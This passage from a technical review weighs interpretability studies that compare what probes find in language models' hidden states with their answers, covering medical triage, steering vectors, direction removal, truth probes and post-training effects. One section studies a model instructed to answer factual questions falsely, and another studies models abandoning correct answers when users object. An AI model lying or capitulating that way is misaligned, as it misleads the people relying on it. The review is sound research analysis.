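On the codes, hidden states performed very well alone but added almost nothing. There was little room for improvement, since a classifier that received only Qwen's codes already scored 0.983. On multiple choice, hidden states raised the score by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the detector also received the model's written explanation.

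How much hidden states improve predictions of correct answers also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes of hidden states with classifiers that used only features of the question. The probe predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better for Qwen3-1.7B on the study's own questions, but 21 to 25 points better for Llama 3.2 3B on two standard sets of factual questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included examples of refusing questions that the model would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Such training might strengthen a signal of whether the model can answer, but the study did not test this.

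### Recognition, recall and the remaining gap

The claim of hidden knowledge is strongest for recognition, since models can often pick out or confirm a fact that they fail to produce. This holds for small open models and much larger commercial ones, and researchers can detect it with P(True) or multiple-choice questions, without access to hidden states. In these cases the outputs contain the information when the question is asked in another form, much as the answer margin did in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues.

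Ranking proposed answers using a model's hidden states can be more accurate than relying on the model's own judgment of them, mainly for obscure facts in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and for common misconceptions. The advantage is small or absent on standard questions.

Using this information to choose answers raises accuracy only a little. In *Inside-Out*, the models were right 21.2% of the time when they always took the most likely next token. Choosing the most likely of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe rated highest raised it to 23.7%. Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external knowledge but gained only 1.0 percentage point from the probe, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3. A probe can rank the right answer above a wrong one in many pairs and still not rank the right answer first overall.

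When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0%, so most of the possible improvement depended on them supplying the answer. To show that the hidden states already contained the fact, a probe would have to identify it from the question alone, before the model received or wrote any candidate.

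## Medical triage: errors a probe detects and steering rarely repairs

A patient's message can contain all the evidence of danger, so a probe can test for it before the model writes anything. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Qwen2.5-7B. The best one separated dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45% of the dangerous cases. The researchers then tried four ways of steering models towards the right answer, and the most successful corrected 24% of the misses.

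They conclude that the model has near-perfect internal knowledge of the hazards and fails to act on it. The hidden states do contain a lot of information that the answers leave out. But the reported gap of 53 percentage points compares two different kinds of measures, and the failed repairs don't show that the model fails to use the information the probe detects.

### How the study counted a miss

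A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these contain a hazard, such as an overdose, a drug interaction or a privacy problem. The other 200 are real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 contain a hazard. Three physicians agreed on a label for every case.

The model had to decide whether a message contained a hazard and recommend what to do. A program then searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", and scored any answer without one as "no hazard". By this count, Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

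The program overlooked many warnings because the prompt presented each message as coming from a care coordinator, so the model often recommended contacting the patient's provider instead of writing "call your doctor". A better list of phrases raised the detection rate to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 misses were probably warnings. The headline gap and the repair experiments use the original list.

### What the 53-point gap measures

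The gap is the probe's AUC minus the model's detection rate (0.982 − 0.451). Unlike an AUC, a detection rate is measured at a single threshold and ignores false alarms, so a model that flagged every message would detect 100% of the hazards and appear to have no gap.

The study does not compare Qwen and the probe on balanced accuracy, but the published counts allow this fairer comparison. Qwen classified 84% of the harmless cases correctly, so its balanced accuracy was 0.65. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so its balanced accuracy was between 0.95 and 0.97, depending on how those errors were split between hazards and harmless cases. The gap is about 30 points.

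A misplaced threshold explains little of it. If we make the usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal variance, Qwen's rates correspond to a d′ of 0.89, and even the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.67. The threshold correction that fixed the logic answers would therefore barely help here. The better list of phrases could change this estimate, since both rates depend on which answers count as warnings.

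The source of the cases is a more serious problem for the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A classifier that labelled every physician-written message a hazard and every other message harmless would have an AUC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report a separate probe for each source, so some of the probe's 0.982 may come from differences in writing style.

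Still, the source of a case, which the probe might detect from writing style, cannot explain the whole gap between the probe and Qwen's answers. An AUC of 0.982 means that the probe wrongly orders about 680 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. In 11,232 of those pairs, both cases come from the same source. Even if all the mistakes were in these same-source pairs, the probe's AUC on them would be about 0.94. By the same reasoning, its AUC on the physician-written cases alone must be at least about 0.92, while Qwen's answers on those cases had a balanced accuracy of 0.57.

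It is less clear what the probe detects. Its AUC was already 0.96 at the first layer listed, where the model has done very little processing. The probes also averaged the hidden state over all input positions, and at that depth the average reflects little more than which words occur. A classifier that counted words might have done almost as well, so the result does not show that the model had judged the patient to be in danger. The result also does not show that the cues the probe used reached the last position.

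### Four attempts at repair

The first repair attempt used another model, Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose values a researcher can set by hand. Basu and colleagues changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

The other three methods used Qwen. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of learned features, only some of which are active at a time. The researchers set 20 hazard-related features to their average values for detected hazards. The last two methods both subtract the average state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and add the result to the model's state at the last position, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 method activation patching, although it adds a vector instead of replacing a state.

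| Repair | Misses corrected | Detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| *Random concepts switched off* | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| *Random vector, strength 1* | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
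| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling's results look like what you would get by resampling its answers at random. It had flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards. If each new answer had a 36% chance of containing a warning regardless of the case, 36% of misses would become detections and 64% of detections would become misses. When random concepts were switched off, the corresponding rates were 31% and 62%. Steering may also have had little information to use, because Steerling flagged hazards only slightly more often than harmless cases (35% and 30%), and the study has no probe showing that its hidden states separate the two.

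Intervening with the autoencoder changed no verdict in any condition. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But replacing a hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction normally changes a few answers, as the random vector did, so the intervention may not have reached the output. They could have checked this by using the same code to change a behaviour known to respond to steering.

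The layer 23 vector is the best evidence that something in these states influences the answer. At strength 5, it added a net 10 detections, while a random vector lost 6. At strength 10, it raised detections from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. However, the published steering results cover only hazards. If the vector increased warnings about harmless messages just as much, it would have made the model more likely to warn in general without making it better at recognizing hazards.

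Two features of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues sampled Qwen's original answers at random but always chose the most likely token when steering with vectors. Unless they also regenerated the unsteered answers by choosing the most likely token, some changes come from the sampling rule. About half of the answers counted as misses probably did give a warning, but in other words, so the vector may partly encode the difference between two ways of phrasing the same advice.

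### Why a direction that classifies may not change the answer

Even a perfect probe can give a direction that is useless for steering. Suppose a message has two properties, danger (1 for a hazard, −1 otherwise) and tone (2 if alarmed, −2 if calm). The first number of the hidden state is danger plus tone, and the second is tone alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the tone and recovers the danger exactly. The model's readout has weights (1, 1) and gives a warning when the weighted sum is positive.

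| Message | Hidden state | Probe score | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, alarmed | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Hazard, calm | (−1, −2) | 1 | −3 |
| Harmless, alarmed | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Harmless, calm | (−3, −2) | −1 | −5 |

The model misses the hazard described calmly and raises a false alarm about the harmless message written in an alarmed tone. Adding the probe's weights to a state raises the probe score by 2 but does not change the margin, because the increase in the state's first number and the decrease in its second cancel out. The probe's second weight only removes the effect of tone.

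The difference between the average hazard and the average harmless message is (2, 0), and adding it raises every margin by 2. Adding it twice corrects the missed hazard. Although this model uses the information about danger, steering with a fixed vector cannot correct both errors, because the false alarm has a higher margin than the miss.

Real probes differ from the averages even more than this one does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of 150 probes with their activation patterns. A probe's activation pattern is a vector that describes how the states vary with the probe's score, and it nearly matched the difference between the class averages (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the pattern and the weights was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. The weights also varied more when the probes were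 trained on different questions.

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built from averages to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B instead favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability. It therefore strengthened the wrong answer on a question the model was getting wrong.

### Errors on medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a similar gap on medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each training question ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten attempts at that question were right, and trained a probe to distinguish these errors from other errors.

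This probe is much weaker than the triage probe. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. The abstract presents 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the results section reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. Steering did change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail. The same code could also make the model refuse more borderline requests, but at best refusals rose only from 4 to 9 out of 50.

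Liu's explanation is that the signal for overthinking overlaps with the computation needed to answer. Liu also argues that classification does not single out one direction to intervene on, since probe weights and vectors built from averages sorted errors into three types equally well (51.2% and 51.5%). The probe weights for different types had cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 with one another, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for the average-based vectors. The two methods therefore found different geometry, although these figures don't give the angle between their directions for the same distinction.

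There are simpler reasons why steering failed. The probe recognises a type of error, but it does not show which of the five options is correct. A fixed vector cannot consistently steer the model to the right answer either, because the correct letter changes from question to question. The probe also used the model's state at the end of the response. At the end of the prompt, it scored 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%, so most of the signal did not yet exist when the model started to reason.

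A more flexible intervention did slightly better. Liu trained a small network to compute a separate correction for each hidden state, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that steering rarely repaired errors partly because it used fixed vectors, although the network may have added some computation of its own.

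### Removing what a probe finds

Adding a vector tests whether a direction can change an answer, while removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the removal test in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and deleted its direction from the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict words, compared with 94% before the removal.

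| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

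Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so the last step of BERT's computation evidently relied on it. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

The last row shows how the test can fail. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Even when a removal does no harm, it is evidence only about later computation. BERT may have already used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues point out.

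### Which parts of a truth probe change the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version of the test to a truth probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder split the hidden state into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and another by how much a small change in each would move the margin between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

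Then they removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by match with the probe and by activity | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features that best match the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest effect on the margin | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

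The first ranking does poorly because a feature can match the probe's direction but rarely be active. Accounting for activity almost triples the effect. The study's title could therefore mislead, since this probe's direction does influence the answers, but its weights alone are not enough to identify which features carry that influence.

The influence may have little to do with whether a particular statement is true. In one test, the model was instructed to answer falsely but still answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" (12% of the "True" answers) and 4 from "False" to "True" (4% of the "False" answers), so the larger number of "True" answers does not fully explain the difference. A removal that lowered every margin by the same amount would produce this pattern. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that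 the removal did not restore honest answers, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Setting each feature to its average value instead of zero would preserve the overall balance and show whether the features affect individual answers.

### Unused information or a crude intervention

Steering may fail to correct an error because the model did not use the information that the probe found, or because the model did use it but the intervention was too crude to show this. Evidence from other behaviours makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

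In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 of 100 mildly objectionable requests with a clarifying question. A probe predicted this before the response began, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Steering used the difference between the average hidden states for requests that did and did not get a question. Pushing the hidden states along this direction changed how often the model asked a question, from 0% at one extreme to 86% at the other. Removing the direction from all 80 layers reduced questions from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

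These interventions were much stronger than those in the triage study. Jalal-Kamali added the vector at every position, and the largest vector was about as long as the hidden state. Basu and colleagues added theirs only at the last position and do not report how long the hidden states were, so a strength of 10 could be large or small. Jalal-Kamali's task was also easier to steer, because the same vector can encourage the model to ask a question whatever the request, while correct triage requires different answers to different messages.

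*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when the differences between paired examples point in different directions, or when the two classes overlap along the average difference. In the triage study, the two classes, detected and missed hazards, did overlap along the steering vector (AUC 0.814). The vector's cosine with the direction from harmless cases to hazards was only 0.50.

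Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, argue that a well-validated direction is more likely to affect a model's behavior. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared outcomes only within the same question so that differences in question difficulty could not confound the probe. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUC was 0.778, reduced such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. Removing weaker directions from two other models had no clear effect. But the 95% confidence interval for one of these runs from a drop of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so removing it may have had just as large an effect.

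A removal test on triage could separate the two explanations, provided that the researchers also check whether the removal worked. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets a standard for this. After a complete removal, a probe trained on unaltered states should find every value of the property equally likely. The useful comparison is then between that probe and the model's answers:

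| Probe after removal | Detection of hazards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Unchanged | The model did not use this information |
| Near chance | Falls towards the false-alarm rate | The model used it |
| Still accurate | Unchanged | The removal was incomplete |

Removing the same number of random directions should have no effect. The probe's accuracy should also stay near chance in later layers, since those layers might rebuild the information. Even if both hold, the model could be using a non-linear trace that linear probes miss.

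If detection did fall, the model would be using the information when it catches a hazard, and the misses would need another explanation. To look for one, researchers could use pairs of messages that differ in one detail, such as a safe and a dangerous dose. They could replace the states of the safe message with those of the dangerous one at every position in the middle layers, and in a separate test replace only the component along the probe's direction. Replacing the final state, as in the study of causal questions, would only copy the other answer. If the full replacement produced a warning and the partial one did not, the model would depend on something that the probe's direction does not capture.

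### Using the probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues also suggest running their probe alongside the model to refer suspicious cases to a person, which would work whether or not the model used the information the probe detects. Liu tested a similar idea with a probe for correct answers. Withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 percentage points, to 72.3%. But the probe's AUC was only 0.610, lower than the 0.635 from asking the model how confident it was.

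The source of the cases matters even more when the probe is used as an alarm than when it is used as evidence of what the model knows internally, because a clinic would receive only real messages. The study has only 12 real hazards, and its published AUC of 0.982 is compatible with an AUC as low as 0.70 on real messages. The probe needs testing on many more real messages before anyone relies on it.

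## Judging authorship and negated statements before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after training is another way to find out where its errors arise, because training changes the computation itself, whereas a steering vector changes hidden states from outside. Laubrock compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were mostly near or below chance, and post-training made them worse on average. On a second task, judging negated statements, post-training greatly improved most of the poor answers.

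Laubrock concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. The evidence is fairly good for authorship but weaker for negation, where the representation changed too and the probes may not have detected truth at all.

### The texts and the scores

The three sets contained 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles, and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote 61 of the chat messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239. The answer margin was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

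The table gives the sensitivity d′ of these margins before and after post-training, with the same prompt. A positive d′ means AI texts tend to get higher margins than human texts, and a d′ of zero means chance performance.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
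| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| *Probes (median)* | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. The probes could therefore succeed using little more than vocabulary and style, so their success does not show that a model had identified who wrote a text.

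### Why a threshold offset cannot explain scores below chance

In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text set, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which could result from a threshold offset. But where d′ is negative, moving the threshold to separate the two groups would lower accuracy. Suppose every human text has a margin of −3 and every AI text a margin of −4, so the model calls them all human. A threshold of −3.5 would separate the two groups perfectly but label every text wrongly. An offset shifts all margins equally, so it can't explain why the human texts have higher margins than the AI texts.

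The post-trained Qwen3 8B has a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. The estimate used to predict the gain on the logic task gives a balanced accuracy of about 31% here for a threshold midway between the two groups, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Larger commercial models showed something like an ordinary offset in pilot tests on the chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, but its confidence ratings ranked human and AI messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90. The AUC for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was 0.20 to 0.34.

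### Two lenses between a text and an answer

Laubrock describes these errors using psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a judge who cannot observe the truth directly has to infer it from cues, such as the length of the words in a text. A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and the judge gives each cue some weight. Poor judgments can come from cues with little validity or from badly chosen weights.

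When the judge is a language model, Laubrock splits the judge's side into two stages. The model first encodes the cues in its hidden states, and a fault here is an error of representation. It then weights the cues to produce an answer, and a fault here is an error of readout.

To compare the weights with the validities, Laubrock used 34 properties of the text to predict the true author of each chat message, and then used the same properties to predict each model's margin. The correlation between the two predictions is 1 if the model's answers weight the cues correctly, and negative if they mostly weight them in the wrong direction. After post-training, it was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four of the models. Several of them treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of an AI, although in these chats the students used more long words and adjectives, and the AI messages had more verbs and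 adverbs.

These models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. That would be a prior in the readout, but this explanation can't be tested directly with the data. Post-training can't be the only source of such a stereotype, since the correlation was already −0.53 in Qwen3's base model. In OLMo 2, the correlation rose to 0.37 after the first stage of post-training.

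### What the probes learned from their labels

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled texts from the same set. A probe can learn from the labels that long words point to a human author in these chats, while the model has to answer without that information.

The advantage matters because the cues differ between the sets. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and tested them on the chats, the probes ranked the messages in the wrong order in both Gemma models (median d′ of −0.46) and in Qwen3. Probes trained on the chats reached a median d′ of only 0.37 to 0.87 on the newspaper segments. So a probe without labels from the right set may do no better than the model's answers. Laubrock points out that a negative d′ can come from applying one fixed rule to the wrong kind of text, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the author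 and reports the opposite.

Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt also raised d′ reliably in 8 of 11 cases on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Part of the failure therefore came from missing information about which cues went with which author. But the post-trained model remained worse than its base version in all five comparisons, so the missing information doesn't account for the effect of post-training.

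### When the decline happened

Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons in the table. With two more wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording, so the average decline predicts little about a particular model and prompt.

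For three of the base models, the developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Most of the decline came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in this stage and finished at −0.44, while Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. One version of OLMo 3 declined on the chats only in the next stage, when it learned to prefer the better of two answers.

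Post-training also made five of the six models overreact to a stated share of AI texts. When that share rose from 20% to 80%, their margins should ideally have shifted by 2.77. They shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 before post-training and by 3.67 to 10.93 after it. Some of the increase is a change of scale, because their margins also varied more from text to text after post-training. The shift also depended on wording, as naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B.

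### Joining two checkpoints

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture and start from the same weights, so a researcher can run the early layers of one and pass the result to the later layers of the other. This is called model stitching. On the textbook summaries, it gave these values of d′:

| | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.50 |
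| Early layers from base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Early layers fine-tuned, the rest from base | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The early layers decided the result, whereas the later layers would have done so if post-training had changed only the last steps before the answer. The hybrids are not a clean test, though. Apertus with eight fine-tuned layers scored far below both the base and fine-tuned models, and with only one fine-tuned layer it scored 0.73, above both. On the chats, using early layers from the base model removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but the first eight fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce it.

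Laubrock then used activation patching to swap hidden states between the checkpoints at chosen positions. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the text's states made almost no difference, but swapping those of the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole change. The fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's states, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the fine-tuned ones. Swapping the text's states had no effect in OLMo 2 at any of the 12 layers tested, but in Apertus it transferred roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference at some layers up to layer 12.

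### How early layers can change the readout

Changes in the early layers can affect the readout because each layer applies the same weights at every position, so the early layers process the question as well as the text. In later layers, the hidden states at the question positions determine which information attention draws from the text. Changing the early weights can therefore change which features reach the question positions, even if the hidden states at the text positions barely change.

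The instruction before the text can have a similar influence. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that models form a compact representation of an instruction right after processing it, before they reach the query. Laubrock's prompts opened with an instruction naming the two possible authors. Swapping the states at that instruction alone transferred 34% to 48% of the change to OLMo 2's base model at layers 6 to 10.

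The patching at layer 16 cannot show which computation produced the change, because the question's positions have already collected information from the text by then, and a swap carries all of it along. Training probes on one checkpoint and testing them on the other gives stronger evidence that the text's representation stayed the same. At the text's positions, the probes' d′ fell by at most 0.16 for the chats, the only set where the probes mostly scored below the measurable maximum. At the last position, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) similarly found that the direction for truthfulness was nearly the same in base and post-trained models, while the direction for refusing a request was not.

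Some information disappeared before the models answered. Even when Laubrock trained new probes on the post-trained models, the probes at the last position did worse in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. Whether this loss counts as a readout error or a representation error depends on where it is measured.

A probe may also detect information that a model cannot report. Laubrock cites 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues that identified a small subspace of representations that a model can put into words, and that found post-training shapes what this subspace contains.

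### Negated statements

The second task used 748 pairs of public statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Each pair had one true statement and one false one. The table gives d′, whose highest measurable value is 4.54.

| | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
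| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models are hard to judge because they gave the words "True" and "False" only 18% and 25% of the probability. Apertus and OLMo 2 initially answered "False" almost every time, but a threshold offset was only part of their problem. Even with the best threshold, OLMo 2 would have been only about 66% accurate, by the same kind of estimate as before.

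The perfect probe scores do not establish Laubrock's interpretation that every base model had combined the fact with the negation. Every statement in the set is negated, so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe can score perfectly by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the label, without any information about what "not" does. Testing for the combination would require training a single linear probe on affirmative and negated statements together, because that probe would fail unless the model had already combined the fact with the negation.

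Laubrock's results suggest that two of the base models had not fully done so. Probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe tended to score the true ones higher (0.69 and 3.05). The base models' answers may have followed a familiar association between city and country, which would be a prior that varies from item to item. But that association can't fully explain Apertus's answers. Apertus judged the affirmative statements almost perfectly, so if it had ignored "not" altogether, its d′ on the negated ones would have been near −4.5 instead of −0.88.

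Patching also suggests that the improvement came from the representation, at least in OLMo 2. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement. All later layers still came from the base model, so its readout could already use a properly encoded negation. The figure was 75% when the statement came before the question, so the statement was encoded better even without the question in context. In Apertus, the statement's states transferred at most 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Similar improvements in the answers therefore came mostly from the representation in OLMo 2 and mostly from later processing in Apertus. Results for the two Gemma models were in between or unclear.

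### What the training data teach

The difference between the two tasks may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 of these conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels on these judgments were correct in one version and random in another. The table shows the average d′ of the answers over three runs.

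| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More news of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correctly labeled news greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but pushed them below chance on the chats. New probes at the last position still separated the chats about as well as before fine-tuning, with a d′ of 1.32. The model had learned to use cues that work for news but mislead for chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model also reversed the chats (d′ of −0.44), and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's margins. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04. A classifier trained on word counts from the news reversed the chats too, so the reversal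 comes from the texts, but its scores correlated less with the model's margins (0.32).

This is good causal evidence that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that ordinary instruction tuning has a related effect. The researchers shifted a model's hidden states along one direction and measured the effect on its next answer. In all three model pairs, tuning increased the share of questions for which the effect was negative. But the training study does not explain the original decline in authorship judgments, because the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it.

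Removing a misleading prior does not necessarily fix the answers either. Laubrock also asked the models whether hotel reviews were genuine, and probes separated real from fake ones with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0. The base models mostly judged by whether a review was positive, which accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Post-training cut this to between 2% and 32% in five of the six models. Two of them became clearly better at telling real reviews from fake ones, one got worse, and none had a d′ above 0.86 in its answers.

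### When post-training weakens the representation

Post-training sometimes seems to damage the representation of the input itself. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B word-association tasks, such as matching "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". The base model linked "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time, and the post-trained model 91.4%, where 50% means no preference. When the prompt stated such stereotypes openly, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time, and the post-trained model 8.1%.

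Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the 8-billion-parameter versions. They inserted the hidden states of "black" and "white" from the association tasks into a prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, this raised the probability of "color" relative to "race" by 0.188. In the base model, the two were almost balanced (−0.022). Inserting states from names associated with a race made "race" much more likely than "color" in the post-trained model, so it could still represent race when the context was clear.

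The repair worked best early in the network. Replacing the states of the two words with states from the prompt "Race: black and white" reduced biased associations from 97.3% to 71.2%, while replacements after layer 18 did little or nothing. Fine-tuning on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced biased associations to 42.3% when it changed only the early layers, and to 58.7% when it changed only the late ones. The later layers apparently gave less biased answers once the racial meaning was present, as we would expect if the problem was in the representation.

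The evidence that race was missing is less direct because it relies on the post-trained model's own answers to the question about race or colour. Post-training may have changed how the model answers that question rather than how it represents the words. Swapping states between the base and post-trained models, as Laubrock did, would help separate the two. It is also unclear how much of the association concerns people, since the post-trained 70B model gave the biased pairing 93.6% of the time when the prompt made clear that the words meant colours. Sun and colleagues count any association that people could plausibly interpret as racial.

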